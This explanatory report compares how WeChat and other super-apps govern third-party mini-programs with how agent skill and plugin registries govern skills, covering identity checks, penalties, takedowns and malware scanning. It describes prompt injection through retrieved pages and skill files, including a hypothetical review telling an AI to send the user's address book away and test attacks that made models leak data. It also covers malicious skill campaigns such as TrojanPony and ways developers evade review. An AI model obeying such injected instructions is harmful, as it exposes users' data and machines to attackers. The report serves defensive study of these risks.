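# What Super-App Mini-Program Governance Teaches About Agent Skills and Plugins

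## Mini-programs, agent skills and the platforms that host them

A super-app is a mobile app, such as WeChat or Alipay in China, that runs other developers' small programs inside itself. People use these mini-programs to order food, pay a bill or play a game without installing anything separately. Tencent, which owns WeChat, introduced them there in 2017. *SoK*, a survey of super-app security (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), counts more than twenty large app platforms that had followed within about six years. A mini-program comes from an outside developer and may access the user's phone number, location and money, so the super-apps developed rules on who may publish, what the platform checks beforehand, which data a program may read and how the platform punishes developers who break them.

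AI agents now use outside components too. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by choosing and taking actions through tools, such as searching files, running commands or sending messages. Users extend their agents with skills, which are folders of written instructions, and with connections to outside services, often from developers they know nothing about. This raises much the same worries as mini-programs do. How far the super-apps' rules can help depends on how similar the underlying arrangements are.

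### The three parties to a mini-program

A mini-program's front end, the part the user sees, is a package of code similar to an ordinary web page. It runs inside the super-app's client on the phone. The client is the host, meaning the software that runs a third party's component and controls what that component can access. The developer usually also runs a server for things like stock and orders. The super-app company supplies the client and a cloud that stores user accounts, phone numbers, addresses and the mini-program packages.

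Suppose someone in WeChat wants a cup of tea delivered. The tea shop has already registered a developer account with proof of identity, uploaded its mini-program package and waited for WeChat to check it. When the customer taps the shop, the WeChat client fetches the package and runs it. The mini-program's front end needs the customer's location to find the nearest branch but can't access the phone's GPS directly, so it calls `getLocation`. The call goes through an interface layer to the client, which shows a permission prompt and returns the coordinates only if the customer agrees.

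The courier needs a phone number, which is stored in WeChat's cloud. WeChat encrypts the number with a temporary "session key" and sends the encrypted text to the shop's server. To decrypt it, the server gets the session key from WeChat by presenting the AppSecret, a master key that WeChat issued to the developer and that nobody else should hold. WeChat similarly ties the tokens for fetching user data to one mini-program, so a second mini-program that steals the shop's token cannot use it without the matching ID and AppSecret.

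To place the order, the front end sends it to the shop's server. The WeChat client allows the request only over an encrypted connection, and only to web domains that the developer listed in advance and WeChat checked. The front end then calls the payment function, and WeChat may first check that the shop has filed the required business certificates. Nearly every step therefore passes through WeChat, but the shop's server runs outside it. Once that server has decrypted the phone number, WeChat has no technical way to control what happens to it.

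### What an agent installs

A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md, according to Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format. That file contains a short block of metadata followed by instructions in formatted text. Scripts, reference documents and templates are optional. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that some packages on public registries, the catalogues from which people install them, also include a container specification, which describes the isolated environment in which the scripts should run.

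Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in October 2025 and left it open for any agent software to adopt. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the opening of one of Anthropic's own skills, web-artifacts-builder. Its description reserves it for complex web pages, not simple single-file ones. The body is a list of steps: set up the project by running a script from the folder, edit the generated code, bundle everything into one file with a second script, show the result to the user and, if necessary, test it. Most skills are similarly modest. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) measured software engineering skills from four marketplaces and found that they averaged 2,078 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), or perhaps three pages of prose.

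The host first gives the model only each skill's name and description. If a skill appears to match the task, the model loads the full SKILL.md, and it opens scripts and reference files only when the instructions refer to them. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this three-level scheme "progressive disclosure". The matching is probabilistic, and Destefanis and colleagues point out that no compiler or type checker verifies it. The model may never pick a skill that has a vague description, and it may do the task wrongly, without any error message, if the instructions are unclear.

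A tool server, by contrast, is an outside service whose functions an agent can call, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections. The server supplies a list of functions, each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes, and the host gives this list to the model. When the model writes out a call, the host sends it to the server, which runs the function and returns the result as text for the model. The description is the model's only information about what a function does, and it may be incomplete. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% contained undocumented high-risk operations.

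An agent plugin bundles these parts. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, defines a plugin as a directory of skills, agents, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments), MCP servers and other components that the host installs and loads as one unit. Most plugins come from a "marketplace", a catalogue that lists plugins and where to fetch them.

A bundle can hold very little. ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026. Its *RADAAR* page offers a plugin from a company that sells social-media management. The user installs it with one command, enables it and adds an API key, which is a password for software. The agent then has 94 new tools for tasks such as scheduling posts, reading statistics and sending messages from an inbox. The plugin forwards every call to these tools to RADAAR's own MCP server. Someone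 who inspects the plugin's files can learn what the tools are for, but not what the server does with a call. In the tea order example, this would be close to a developer's server with hardly any front end.

### Why instructions act like code

A skill can cause effects on a computer even if it contains no program. The host combines the user's request, the loaded skills and the results of earlier tool calls into one text for the model. The model continues that text, and the host executes any commands the model writes. An instruction in SKILL.md to bundle the code with a script therefore causes that script to run, much as a line of a program would, with the model acting as the interpreter.

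The likeness is not exact, because a model interprets each line in light of the rest of its context and may skip the line or improvise. The text also has no power by itself, so an instruction to delete a folder does nothing on a host that grants no access to files. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) distinguish what a skill's text declares, what the host permits and what the agent does, and they note that identical text can carry different capabilities on different hosts. Most skills do seem to call for some such access. Xiong and Zhang ran text-matching rules over 64,324 readable skills from ClawHub and found wording that suggests shell commands, network use, credentials or similar powers in 85% of them, though a match shows only that the words are present.

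Instructions and data reach the model as the same kind of text, so an attacker can put instructions in the data to make the model follow them instead of the user's. This is called prompt injection. For example, an agent comparing tea shops might open a page of customer reviews, one of which contains an instruction for any AI assistant to send the user's address book to a stranger. This attack is indirect because the hostile text is in material that the agent retrieves. Guo and colleagues trace the indirect form to 2023 work by Greshake and colleagues.

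A skill file is a convenient place for an injection because the agent loads the file in order to follow it, and attackers have already published malicious skills. Skill-Inject, a 2026 test by Schmotz and colleagues, tried attacks through skill files on leading models. The highest success rate was 80%, and the attacks made models leak data and behave like ransomware.

Super-apps faced a narrower version of the problem. JavaScript's eval() function runs any string of text as code. Yang and colleagues report that mini-programs cannot use it, because an attacker might insert code into the string. A platform can leave eval() out of its engine, but no one can remove the equivalent from a language model, because the model is meant to act on written instructions.

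### How large the two ecosystems are

WeChat is the largest super-app. WeChat and Weixin, its mainland Chinese version, had a combined 1,418 million monthly accounts at the end of 2025 (Tencent, *2025 Annual Report*, 2026) and 1,449 million on 30 September 2026 (Tencent's third-quarter results, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三個月及九個月業績公布*, 2026). Mini-programs reach a large part of that audience. The data firm QuestMobile counted 973 million monthly users of WeChat's mini-programs in March 2026, 644 million of Alipay's and 273 million of those in Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app (黄, *微信支付宝双双下场*). WeChat's AI assistant, which can call mini-programs, had 30 million daily users by November 2026 (凤凰网科技, *腾讯张军谈Q3财报*, 2026).

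The number of programs is less certain. Yang and colleagues report more than 3.5 million for WeChat, with over 600 million daily users. They cite a Tencent report for the third quarter of 2023, but their paper appeared in June 2023, so the count must be from before that quarter. PocketGamer.biz's *WeChat Mini Games crosses 500m monthly active users* puts the number of WeChat mini-game developers at 500,000, up from about 400,000 a year earlier, and more than 80% of them are teams of fewer than 30 people.

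The number of super-apps outside China depends on the definition used. *Unpacking the Threats of All-in-One Mobile Super Apps* (Lin, 2024) lists ten in seven countries, including Paytm in India, Zalo in Vietnam and the Singaporean delivery app Grab. Yang and colleagues, including Lin, had left Grab out because it mostly showed its own web pages and had not fully opened to outside developers. They counted only platforms that admit outside developers and exclusively host and vet the packages, and found 15.

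Skills are eight years younger than mini-programs and already as numerous. In July 2026, Destefanis and colleagues collected 3,797,117 SKILL.md files from 282,200 public repositories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Half of them (50.5%) were exact copies of another file, leaving 1,877,981 distinct texts. Private repositories would add to both numbers. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) reports that SkillsMP, a site that indexes public skill files from GitHub, listed 1,640,440 on 6 June 2026. Very few were identical, so SkillsMP may remove copies before listing the files.

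ClawHub is far smaller, and its rapid growth has slowed. Xiong and Zhang reconstructed 33,399 listings for 20 March 2026 and counted 65,175 on 22 June, but only 68,096 on 14 July. Both hobbyists and established companies publish skills. A July 2026 crawl for *@skills* (2026) found 138 official skills from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, 92 from Google, and others from the payments firm Stripe.

WeChat's figures measure use, while a count of SKILL.md files includes drafts, demonstrations and folders that no agent has ever loaded. Even on ClawHub, where people do download skills, the top tenth of skills accounted for 47% of all downloads.

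### Four conditions that made super-app controls workable

Four features of the mini-program system did much to make its controls workable. Grouping them this way helps compare platforms, but it is not an established theory, and other groupings are possible. Yang and colleagues, for instance, sort thirteen security mechanisms by whether they copy older platforms, isolate programs from one another or rely on vetting.

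The first condition is that the host runs the component. A mini-program's front end executes in the super-app's own engine and can reach the phone or the user's account only through functions that the host provides. The host can therefore show a prompt, refuse a call or leave out eval(). Even with mini-programs, the host runs only part of the program, since the developer's server runs elsewhere.

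The host is also the only distributor. Android lets people install apps from outside the official store, but super-apps require every mini-program to come through the in-app store. A developer whose program fails review has no other way to reach users on that platform.

A mini-program's behaviour is largely fixed in a package that the platform can inspect before release. Super-apps ban "hot updates", meaning new code that arrives after review without a fresh submission, so that people run the same program that reviewers saw. Behaviour can still change after review, however. A server can change its responses at any time, and Yang and colleagues describe how a malicious developer can get round the ban by building an interpreter into the package.

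Last, the user starts each action in a mini-program. They look for the tea shop, open it and tap the order button, so a permission prompt clearly relates to what they are doing when it appears. With an agent, as 黄 observes, the user states a need and the platform interprets it and selects the service.

The table applies the conditions to three ways of getting a skill or plugin. A closed agent directory here means a catalogue that an AI company runs for its own agent, with every other source blocked.

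| Condition | Mini-program | Closed agent directory | Open registry | Skill copied from a code repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host runs the component | Front end yes, developer's server no | Skills yes, tool servers no | Skills yes, tool servers no | Yes |
| The host is the only distributor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Behaviour is largely fixed in inspectable code | Yes | Only for scripts | Only for scripts | Only for scripts, and perhaps nobody inspects them |
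| A person starts each action | Yes | Often not | Often not | Often not |

Real products don't always fit in one column. Claude Code has marketplaces, but a user can also load a plugin from a folder someone gives them, so even a strict marketplace would not have sole distribution. The open registries ClawHub and SkillsMP control publication differently, according to *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), a scan of 6,309 listings across the two. At the most open end of the range, Vercel's *The Agent Skills Directory* offers a single command that installs a skill from a named repository into Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and many other agents. Developers also copy folders between repositories without formal review.

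A company could make itself the sole distributor by closing its agent to other sources. The last two rows are harder to change because they depend on the model, not on how skills are distributed. A reviewer can read an entire SKILL.md, probably with less effort than a package of JavaScript, and still not know what an agent will do with it in a given run. As for who starts the action, Claude Code's *Plugins reference* describes skills as shortcuts that either the user or Claude can invoke, and when Claude invokes one, the user may not have known it existed. A host can require the user to act at chosen points, as WeChat's assistant does when it leaves the user to confirm and pay for a purchase.

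## Verifying developers, penalising them and removing what they publish

Banning an account achieves little if its owner can quickly open another, so super-apps identify developers before they publish anything. On WeChat, every mini-program belongs either to a registered organisation or to a named individual with an identity document, and the licence checks, naming rules and penalties all depend on that link to an identified owner.

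### From an account to a legal person

When the tea shop from the earlier example opens a developer account, it first declares whether it is a company, government body, media organisation, other organisation or individual, the categories listed in WeChat's *Description of product positioning and functions*. A company can prove its identity by paying Tencent from its corporate bank account, so Tencent in effect relies on the checks the bank made when it opened that account. The company can instead use WeChat's verification service for 300 yuan (about $40), but some functions then stay off until it passes. According to BestHub's developer guide, *How to Register and Certify an Enterprise WeChat Mini Program*, the fee is non-refundable and companies must renew the verification every year.

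To verify developers, WeChat asks companies and sole traders for a business licence. Its operating rules also require an administrator with a genuine personal WeChat account, so the platform has a person to contact as well as a company. Alipay's *Merchant onboarding* describes a broadly similar process, in which the applicant fills in a "Know Your Business" page, after which the super-app's administrators decide whether to let the applicant build mini-programs.

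The developer also picks the categories of service it will offer and must stay within them. A tea shop that starts selling wine without applying for the relevant category breaks the rules. Some categories require a government licence, and a developer who submits forged documents risks both penalties from WeChat and legal action. WeChat opens fewer categories to individuals than to organisations. Its mini-game rules, for example, currently bar individual developers from offering card, fishing and role-playing games.

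### China's filing requirement

Since September 2023 the Chinese state has collected these identities too. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice that August (No. 105 of 2023) that bars anyone from offering an information service through an app in China without first filing the app (Global Law Office, 2023). The ministry's explanation, which appeared in 中国电子报's *着力提升对APP监管效能 促进互联网行业高质量发展* (2023), cites Article 23 of China's law against telecom and online fraud as the basis and presents the requirement as an extension of the filing system that websites have followed since 2000. Mini-programs count as apps under the notice. Those already online had until the end of March 2024 to file or face removal, according to China Briefing's *All Apps and Mini Programs to be Registered*.

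WeChat's *Small Program Filing Operation Guidelines* require developers to begin a filing by uploading identity documents for the organisation, its head and the person responsible for the mini-program. An individual needs only an identity card or passport. The person responsible then completes a face check against a plain background, without a hat, headphones or mask. WeChat reviews the application within one or two working days and may telephone the people named in it.

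The ministry then texts the recipient a code, which they must enter on the ministry's website within 24 hours, or the system automatically rejects the filing. Finally, the provincial communications authority reviews the application, which takes one to 20 working days. If it approves the application, it issues a filing number, and the developer can then release the mini-program.

A developer in a regulated field must get another authority's approval before filing. News services need a licence from the internet regulator, ride-hailing companies need a taxi licence, and sites offering information about medicines need a certificate from the provincial drug regulator. Publishing, video, religion, finance and after-school tuition have similar requirements.

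The filing shows who is responsible for a mini-program, but very little about whether its code is safe. A fraudster with a real company and a real identity card could pass every step, though the platform and the authorities would then know whom to look for.

### Who may use a name

The platform can also check a mini-program's name against the developer's verified identity. WeChat's rules forbid developers from using someone else's trademark or logo without permission, and applicants who want to use one must supply a certificate or an authorisation. A fan club, for example, needs permission from the star's agency. A name can also fail because it resembles a brand, and the rules reject "WeChat Little Assistant" and misspellings such as "tencet" and "wecha". WeChat's *Common Rejections of Weixin Mini Programs* contains similar restrictions on names, descriptions and logos.

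A name must also be distinct from those of existing mini-programs and popular apps, and it can't be just a general search term. WeChat gives the example of a shop called "shorts and skirts", which should add its brand to the name. WeChat can apply these rules fairly easily because it is the only distributor and so has one list of names to check. The rules also discourage mini-programs that closely resemble existing ones in content or function, which protects users from confusion but favours developers who published first.

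### How penalties escalate

WeChat has many options short of a ban. It can stop users from sharing a mini-program, hide it from search, switch off its payments or prevent people from opening it. The operating rules match these measures to particular offences, usually with harsher ones for repeat offenders. The table gives four examples.

| Offence | First response | If it continues or is serious |
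|---|---|---|
| Offering services outside the declared category | A reminder with a deadline | Restrictions, then removal |
| Selling votes in a contest | Three days to fix it, then loss of the payment function | Permanent ban; if several of the developer's accounts offend, WeChat may refuse to register or verify it again |
| Steering mini-game players to other programs with intrusive links | A warning, then suspension of the links for three days and later seven | Players locked out for 7, 15 or 30 days, or permanent removal |
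| Evading review, for example by showing different users different content | Loss of sharing and search | Permanent removal and refusal to serve the developer |

WeChat also has financial leverage over developers. It can require a deposit from mini-programs that sell things and use it to settle disputes with customers. It can also ask the payment institution to withhold a seller's takings for a period. If Tencent confirms that a mini-game developer harmed users or broke the law, it may keep the developer's unsettled balance as damages. Mini-game developers also have a credit score, which covers all accounts registered under the same name and can affect what each account may do. Developers have five days to appeal against a change in the score, and Tencent's decision is final.

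For most other penalties, developers can correct the problem and resubmit the mini-program through an appeal channel. Tencent may close that channel to a developer who repeatedly fails to meet the requirements, so it both imposes penalties and controls how long developers can contest them.

WeChat's harshest measures apply to the legal person behind a mini-program, not only to the mini-program itself. WeChat may refuse all service to an offender and its connected entities, so a banned developer cannot simply move to a sister company. Connected entities include parent companies, subsidiaries and firms that share a controlling owner, director or senior manager. When the offence is evading review, WeChat also counts violations by connected entities towards the same total.

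Suppose a fraudster earns an amount *g* from each identity before the platform bans it, and a replacement identity costs *c*. Abuse is profitable as long as *g* is larger than *c*. Faster detection lowers *g*, and identity checks raise *c*. If a new account requires only an email address, *c* is close to zero, and the platform has to catch abuse almost immediately to make it unprofitable. On WeChat, a replacement may require a licensed company with no visible connection to the banned one, a new person willing to show their face and identity card, and a wait of up to a month. An established business has more to lose, including its customers and the name they find it by.

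The rules also suggest that *c* is too low to stop everyone. WeChat forbids developers from controlling accounts in bulk or running many near-identical accounts that funnel users elsewhere, and it punishes outside firms that sell technical help with evading review. It would hardly need these provisions if verification kept each offender to one account, so some people presumably lend or sell their identities.

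WeChat's operating rules contain no totals for warnings, suspensions or bans, and Tencent does not appear to publish any elsewhere, so it is hard to tell how often WeChat uses these powers. The case for verified identity as a deterrent therefore rests on reasoning about developers' incentives rather than on measured rates of reoffending.

### What open registries ask of a publisher

Open skill registries generally require much less of publishers. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 98,380 skills from two of the largest community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP. Both build their catalogues mainly by crawling public GitHub repositories, and neither vets the skills it lists. A publisher therefore needs little more than a GitHub account and may never have dealt with the registry.

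Without identity checks, a registry can do little about misleading names. Package registries often put a publisher's prefix, called a scope (unrelated to permission scopes), before each package name. A user who sees a company's name in the prefix will assume that the company published the package. "Scope squatting" means claiming a company's prefix without being that company. In *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*, Underhill (2026) reported on the practice there in June 2026. On WeChat, an applicant would have needed to prove the right to use a company's brand.

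Impersonation is also common among skills that researchers have confirmed to be malicious. Liu and colleagues found 157 such skills and attributed 54.1% of them, or about 85, to a single actor who used a template to imitate known brands. Identity checks seem well suited to abuse this concentrated, because a single ban could have removed all 85 skills if they had been traced to one verified person. However, the 54.1% is a share of malicious skills and doesn't show what share of attacks or victims the actor accounted for. The actor might also have paid for several identities if the registries had required verification.

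Public exposure alone did not stop attackers on ClawHub. The security firm Koi first found 341 malicious skills there, and its update to *ClawHavoc* put the total at 824 by 16 February 2026. ClawHub grew from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700 over the same period, so the malicious share fell from about 12% to 8%. Some of the new finds may also be older skills that the first scan missed. Still, attackers evidently found it worthwhile to keep publishing, and Koi's later finds included fake security scanners.

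Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes a larger campaign of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers. These were listed more than 600 times across public registries and catalogues. A ban by one registry would not have removed the listings in the others, because the registries share no record of who the publishers are.

### Why removal reaches mini-programs but not skills

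Registries respond when researchers report malicious skills. Maintainers removed all 157 that Liu and colleagues reported. But when a registry indexes GitHub, removing a skill only deletes its catalogue entry. People can no longer find the skill there, but the repository and any copies on users' computers can remain.

The TrojanPony campaign shows how much can remain. The security firm AIR described it on 26 November 2026, and ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) details AIR's findings. Since July, an attacker had been publishing copies of popular coding skills under names such as "ponytail-improved". The copies worked like the originals but also included a genuine, digitally signed updater from the text editor Notepad++. When the updater ran, it loaded a malicious file from the same folder, and that file installed a trojan that steals passwords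 and other credentials. Some of the skills did this during installation, and others only when the agent used them.

The attacker's original account no longer exists, but on 26 November AIR counted 487 public repositories that still carried the malware. Most of them, 413, were forks, which are copies of a repository held by other GitHub accounts. According to IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), 51 of the other 74 were connected with a fake PC version of the game GTA VI, 20 were legitimate repositories that the attacker had broken into, and three were fraudulent AI desktop apps. Because these 74 were not ordinary copies of the skills, the figure of 487 overstates the number of malicious skills, but the 413 forks alone show that copies can survive when the original disappears.

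Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that skills.sh, Vercel's skills directory, still listed the fake ponytail skill with an install command on 29 November. Three security scanners had passed the skill. Even the easiest step, deleting the entry, had not happened three days after AIR published its findings.

WeChat can do better because every user gets the mini-program from WeChat and runs it in WeChat's client. If the tea shop's program turned out to steal passwords, WeChat could stop serving the package and have the client refuse to open it, without having to find each phone or ask users to delete anything. The penalties for mini-games show that this works, since WeChat can lock players out of a game for seven days and then let them back in.

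An installed skill is a folder of files on the user's own computer. Claude Code, for instance, keeps skills in a directory under the user's home folder and can load them without contacting the registry again. The registry can delete its listing but has no way to reach that folder. It may not even have a record of who installed the skill, particularly if people copied it from GitHub or a colleague.

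The agent's host is in a better position than the registry, because it loads the skill each time. It could download a list of known malicious skills and refuse to load any match. It could easily recognise exact copies, which are common on GitHub, by a digital fingerprint of their contents, but changing a single character changes the fingerprint. A looser comparison would catch altered copies, but in a case like TrojanPony it might also block the harmless original, from which the attacker had taken most of the material.

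Blocking the skill would have come too late for people whose computers TrojanPony had already infected. The trojan installs itself outside the skill's directory, in the Windows ProgramData folder, and restarts with the computer. AIR advised victims to reinstall Windows and to use a clean device to change every credential the infected computer held. A skill that runs with the user's full privileges can do lasting damage within seconds, whereas a mini-program's front end can use only what the super-app provides. Recall works well on WeChat partly because mini-programs can do less harm to the phone before they are removed.

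WeChat's recall also has a gap, because WeChat can shut off the front end itself but has to rely on the developer to delete user data from the developer's server. Its rules require the developer to delete that data within 24 hours after the service ends or WeChat terminates it, unless the user has agreed in writing that the developer may keep it. A developer whom WeChat has just banned for fraud may not comply.

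### What identity checks cost

Identity checks can also deter people who mean no harm. When China announced its filing requirement, Jiang interviewed Li An, who runs a five-person studio, for *China's small independent developers see local innovation being stifled*. Li expected higher expenses for apps already on the market and called the process "a great deterrent" for small firms still trying out ideas. Li also worried that a wait of up to 20 days would prevent developers from launching and changing apps quickly. This is one developer's prediction from before the rule took effect.

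Individuals face further obstacles. If the address on their identity card is in a different province from the one where they file, they may also need a residence permit. WeChat's *Frequently Asked Questions* list 11 provinces and cities where this applies, including Shanghai and Guangdong. For some services, such as paying household bills, WeChat's *Guidelines for the Selection of Mini Program Filing Services* advise against filing as an individual. A large market has developed despite these obstacles, and most of WeChat's mini-game developers work in small teams. But these teams hope to earn money, and someone who shares a skill for free has much less reason to spend a month on paperwork.

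Besides taking time, an identity check removes the anonymity of developers who use a pseudonym because their employer would object to what they publish, or because a government might. In China, identity checks are closely connected to political control, since the same filing process requires official approval for news and religious services, and WeChat's rules forbid anti-government speech. A registry elsewhere would not have to copy this. It could verify publishers privately and display only their pseudonyms, and a ban would still apply to the person. But the registry would then hold real names that hackers could steal and courts could demand.

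Open-source projects are hard to assign to a single responsible owner, because a project may have dozens of contributors in several countries and no legal entity behind it. Forking is also normal and useful, because it lets anyone repair or extend a project that its author has neglected. If a skill registry adopted WeChat's rule against mini-programs that resemble existing ones, it would forbid many honest forks. TrojanPony took advantage of forking, since a skill called "ponytail-improved" looks like a contribution that open-source users would welcome.

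A registry could use a narrower check on names, letting anyone publish but requiring proof from those who use a company's name or claim to be official. This would barely affect hobbyists, because the burden would fall mainly on companies, which can easily provide the proof. It would help against scope squatting and perhaps against the brand impersonator that Liu and colleagues identified. It would help less against TrojanPony, which mostly copied community skills with no company behind them.

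The registry could also ask for more identification from developers of more powerful skills. WeChat already does something like this when it withholds functions from unverified companies and closes certain categories to individuals. The strictest checks might apply to skills that include executable files, handle payments or need access to passwords, while developers could publish a few pages of writing advice anonymously. But there may be few skills harmless enough to publish that way. If most of the 85% of ClawHub skills that Xiong and Zhang's text matching flagged actually need such powers, a tiered system would check nearly everyone.

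Even a strict check at registration does not protect an account afterwards. The 20 legitimate repositories in the TrojanPony campaign belonged to a real developer, and one of them had 3,300 stars, GitHub's version of a recommendation. The attacker used a stolen access token to add the malware. If GitHub had verified the developer's identity, the repositories would have looked more trustworthy to users, and a ban would have punished the developer whose token was stolen.

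## Reviewing a mini-program or skill before publication

A verified developer can still submit a harmful program, so super-apps also review each program before release. Some agent registries now do something similar, mostly with automated scanners. Researchers have found that much harmful material gets past both kinds of review.

### From upload to release on WeChat

A developer uploads the mini-program package with Tencent's development software and submits that version for review. *Understanding Miniapp Malware*, a study by Yang, Zhang and Lin from the 2025 NDSS security conference, divides the review into a code check and a content check.

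The code check looks for harmful routines and forbidden functions. Since July 2022 WeChat has also banned a list of JavaScript libraries that let a program run new code after approval, because some developers were using them in place of eval(). The content check looks for material such as pornography, hate speech and illegal services. The developer has to remove any problem WeChat finds before the program can go into the store. Once WeChat approves the version, the developer can release it. Users may still report the program later, and WeChat can then take it down.

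The study doesn't separate human review from automated review. With more than four million mini-programs in the store, software presumably does most of the reviewing. But a person or a tool must also open the programs and look at their pages, since one common way to cheat is to show harmless pages during review.

Most shopping mini-programs require a business licence and other proof, while almost none of the subcategories under "tool" require any certificate. A developer with something to hide therefore has a reason to call the program a tool and get a lighter check.

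### Malicious mini-programs that passed

Yang and colleagues had no existing collection of mini-program malware, so they looked for it among programs that had disappeared. By June 2022 they had downloaded 4,595,680 mini-programs from WeChat's official store. Over the next six months, 360,467 of these, or about 8%, disappeared from the store. They searched the missing programs for code that could change a program's behaviour or its pages after review, and labelled the 19,905 programs that had such code as malware.

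All 19,905 malicious programs had been in WeChat's store, so they had passed its review. They make up 0.4% of the programs collected, but this is not the review's failure rate. The researchers couldn't see how many malicious programs WeChat had rejected, and they searched only for malware built to evade review.

Most of the programs were designed to obtain money or personal data. About a quarter contained signs of pyramid selling, and a fifth offered "web earning", which promises users small payments for sharing the program with friends. In a typical case, the "withdraw money" button led to a blank page, which users discovered only after sending the program to their group chats. Another 22% coaxed users into granting access to personal data or into typing it into a text box, a method that avoids WeChat's permission prompt. These figures come from keyword searches and are approximate.

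One program was registered as an information tool and showed calorie counts for foods during review. Later, its developer's server switched it to a game with in-game purchases. Programs registered as tools were heavily over-represented among the malware, probably because they need little paperwork.

Yang and colleagues suggest that WeChat force each program to display every page that a remote setting can switch on. This would expose a page hidden inside the package, but not one that is on the developer's own website and stays blank until the review is over.

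The figure of 19,905 could be too high or too low. The researchers checked 500 of the programs by hand and judged 487 correctly labelled. Ten of the 13 mistakes involved a function called "evaluate" that let shoppers rate their purchases. However, this check tested whether a program contained code for evading review, not whether it had harmed anyone. Some of the code that the study prints as evidence also looks ordinary. One extract matches the template function in Underscore.js, a popular open-source library, and another closely resembles part of the Vue web framework. The study treats a program's removal as confirmation that it was malicious, but programs can also disappear because their owners close them. The count could be too low because it leaves out any malware that WeChat had not yet found.

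### What Anthropic and ClawHub check

Anthropic scans skills and plugins for malware only on Enterprise plans, not on individual or Team plans, according to its support page *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. When someone in an Enterprise organisation uploads or edits a third-party skill or plugin, Claude examines the contents and returns a pass, a warning or a fail, usually within two minutes. Users can dismiss a warning and carry on. A fail blocks the skill unless an owner or another authorised person allows it. The scan has been on by default since October 2026 for organisations that had not already chosen a setting.

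The scan doesn't cover MCP servers, skills shared through them, or skills that were in the organisation before scanning began. It also excludes organisations that manage their own encryption keys, have Anthropic retain none of their data, or use its HIPAA configuration. These organisations may well hold some of the most sensitive data. Anthropic warns that passing the scan doesn't guarantee that a skill is safe.

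Smaller customers have to do the checking themselves. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its marketplace to Team customers in February and introduced the scan in August for Enterprise plans, which require at least 20 seats. Anthropic advises customers to use skills from trusted sources and audit anything else thoroughly, but a Team administrator can see only the names of the skills that employees create, not the files. Under its directory terms, Anthropic is not obliged to monitor what developers list. Microsoft, by contrast, scans every extension in the marketplace for its VS Code editor, at no charge to users.

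ClawHub checks every skill but publishes many that it has doubts about. It first added scanning by VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through about 70 antivirus engines. According to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*, ClawHub also sends each full bundle to VirusTotal's model-based reviewer, and the maintainers called the arrangement "not a silver bullet".

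By 31 May 2026 ClawHub had a longer process. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes it, and some of the paper's authors work for the foundation behind OpenClaw. A publisher uploads a bundle or links to its source. VirusTotal then checks for known malware, and a second scanner searches the files for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords or dangerous commands. A third scanner, Nvidia's SkillSpector, uses a language model to assess what an agent following the instructions would do. ClawScan, another model-based reviewer, weighs these results with the skill's origin and moderation record and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

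ClawScan rated 61.9% of 67,453 public skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. ClawHub handles malicious skills through its takedown process, but for suspicious ones it only advises people to review the skill before trusting it. It therefore leaves users to judge more than a third of its catalogue themselves, whereas WeChat decides for its users whether a program is fit to publish.

### How many skills are dangerous

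Estimates of the share of skills with security problems range from less than 0.2% to about half, mainly because researchers count different things. An early study by Liu and others, summarised in Guo and colleagues' *SkillProbe*, found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Skills that included scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. The study looked for 14 patterns of weakness, many of which could come from honest mistakes, such as leaving a password in a script, rather than from attacks.

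Liu and colleagues examined 98,380 skills for deliberate attacks. They first searched the scripts for suspicious patterns and had a language model read the instructions, which narrowed the collection to 4,287 candidates. They then ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Sending a fake password to an outside server, for example, was strong evidence of theft. During these runs, 762 skills showed at least one warning sign. Two researchers reviewed these independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

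The true number is almost certainly higher. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that the first search had not flagged. Some malicious skills also activate only on a particular date, after a codeword or in a certain environment, so they may do nothing in a 60-second test. Liu and colleagues re-examined 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates to estimate what they had missed. They judged 1.9% to be attacks that unfold over several sessions, which would mean roughly 80 more among all 4,130. A further 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired during the test. The study doesn't establish how many of these would have done harm, so they could add very little to the total or a great deal.

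ClawHub appears to have had a higher rate of malicious skills early in 2026. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills, nearly all from ClawHub, for the security firm Snyk. They found a critical security issue in 13.4% and confirmed 76 skills, or 1.9%, as malicious. They did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged, so the 1.9% is also a minimum.

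### Why scanners disagree

Koc and colleagues compared the results of ClawHub's three scanners on the same 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of them, or 52.8%. All three flagged only 468, or 0.69%. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% had a flag from just one scanner. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose more than half its catalogue, while one that blocked only those flagged by all three scanners would block less than 1% of skills.

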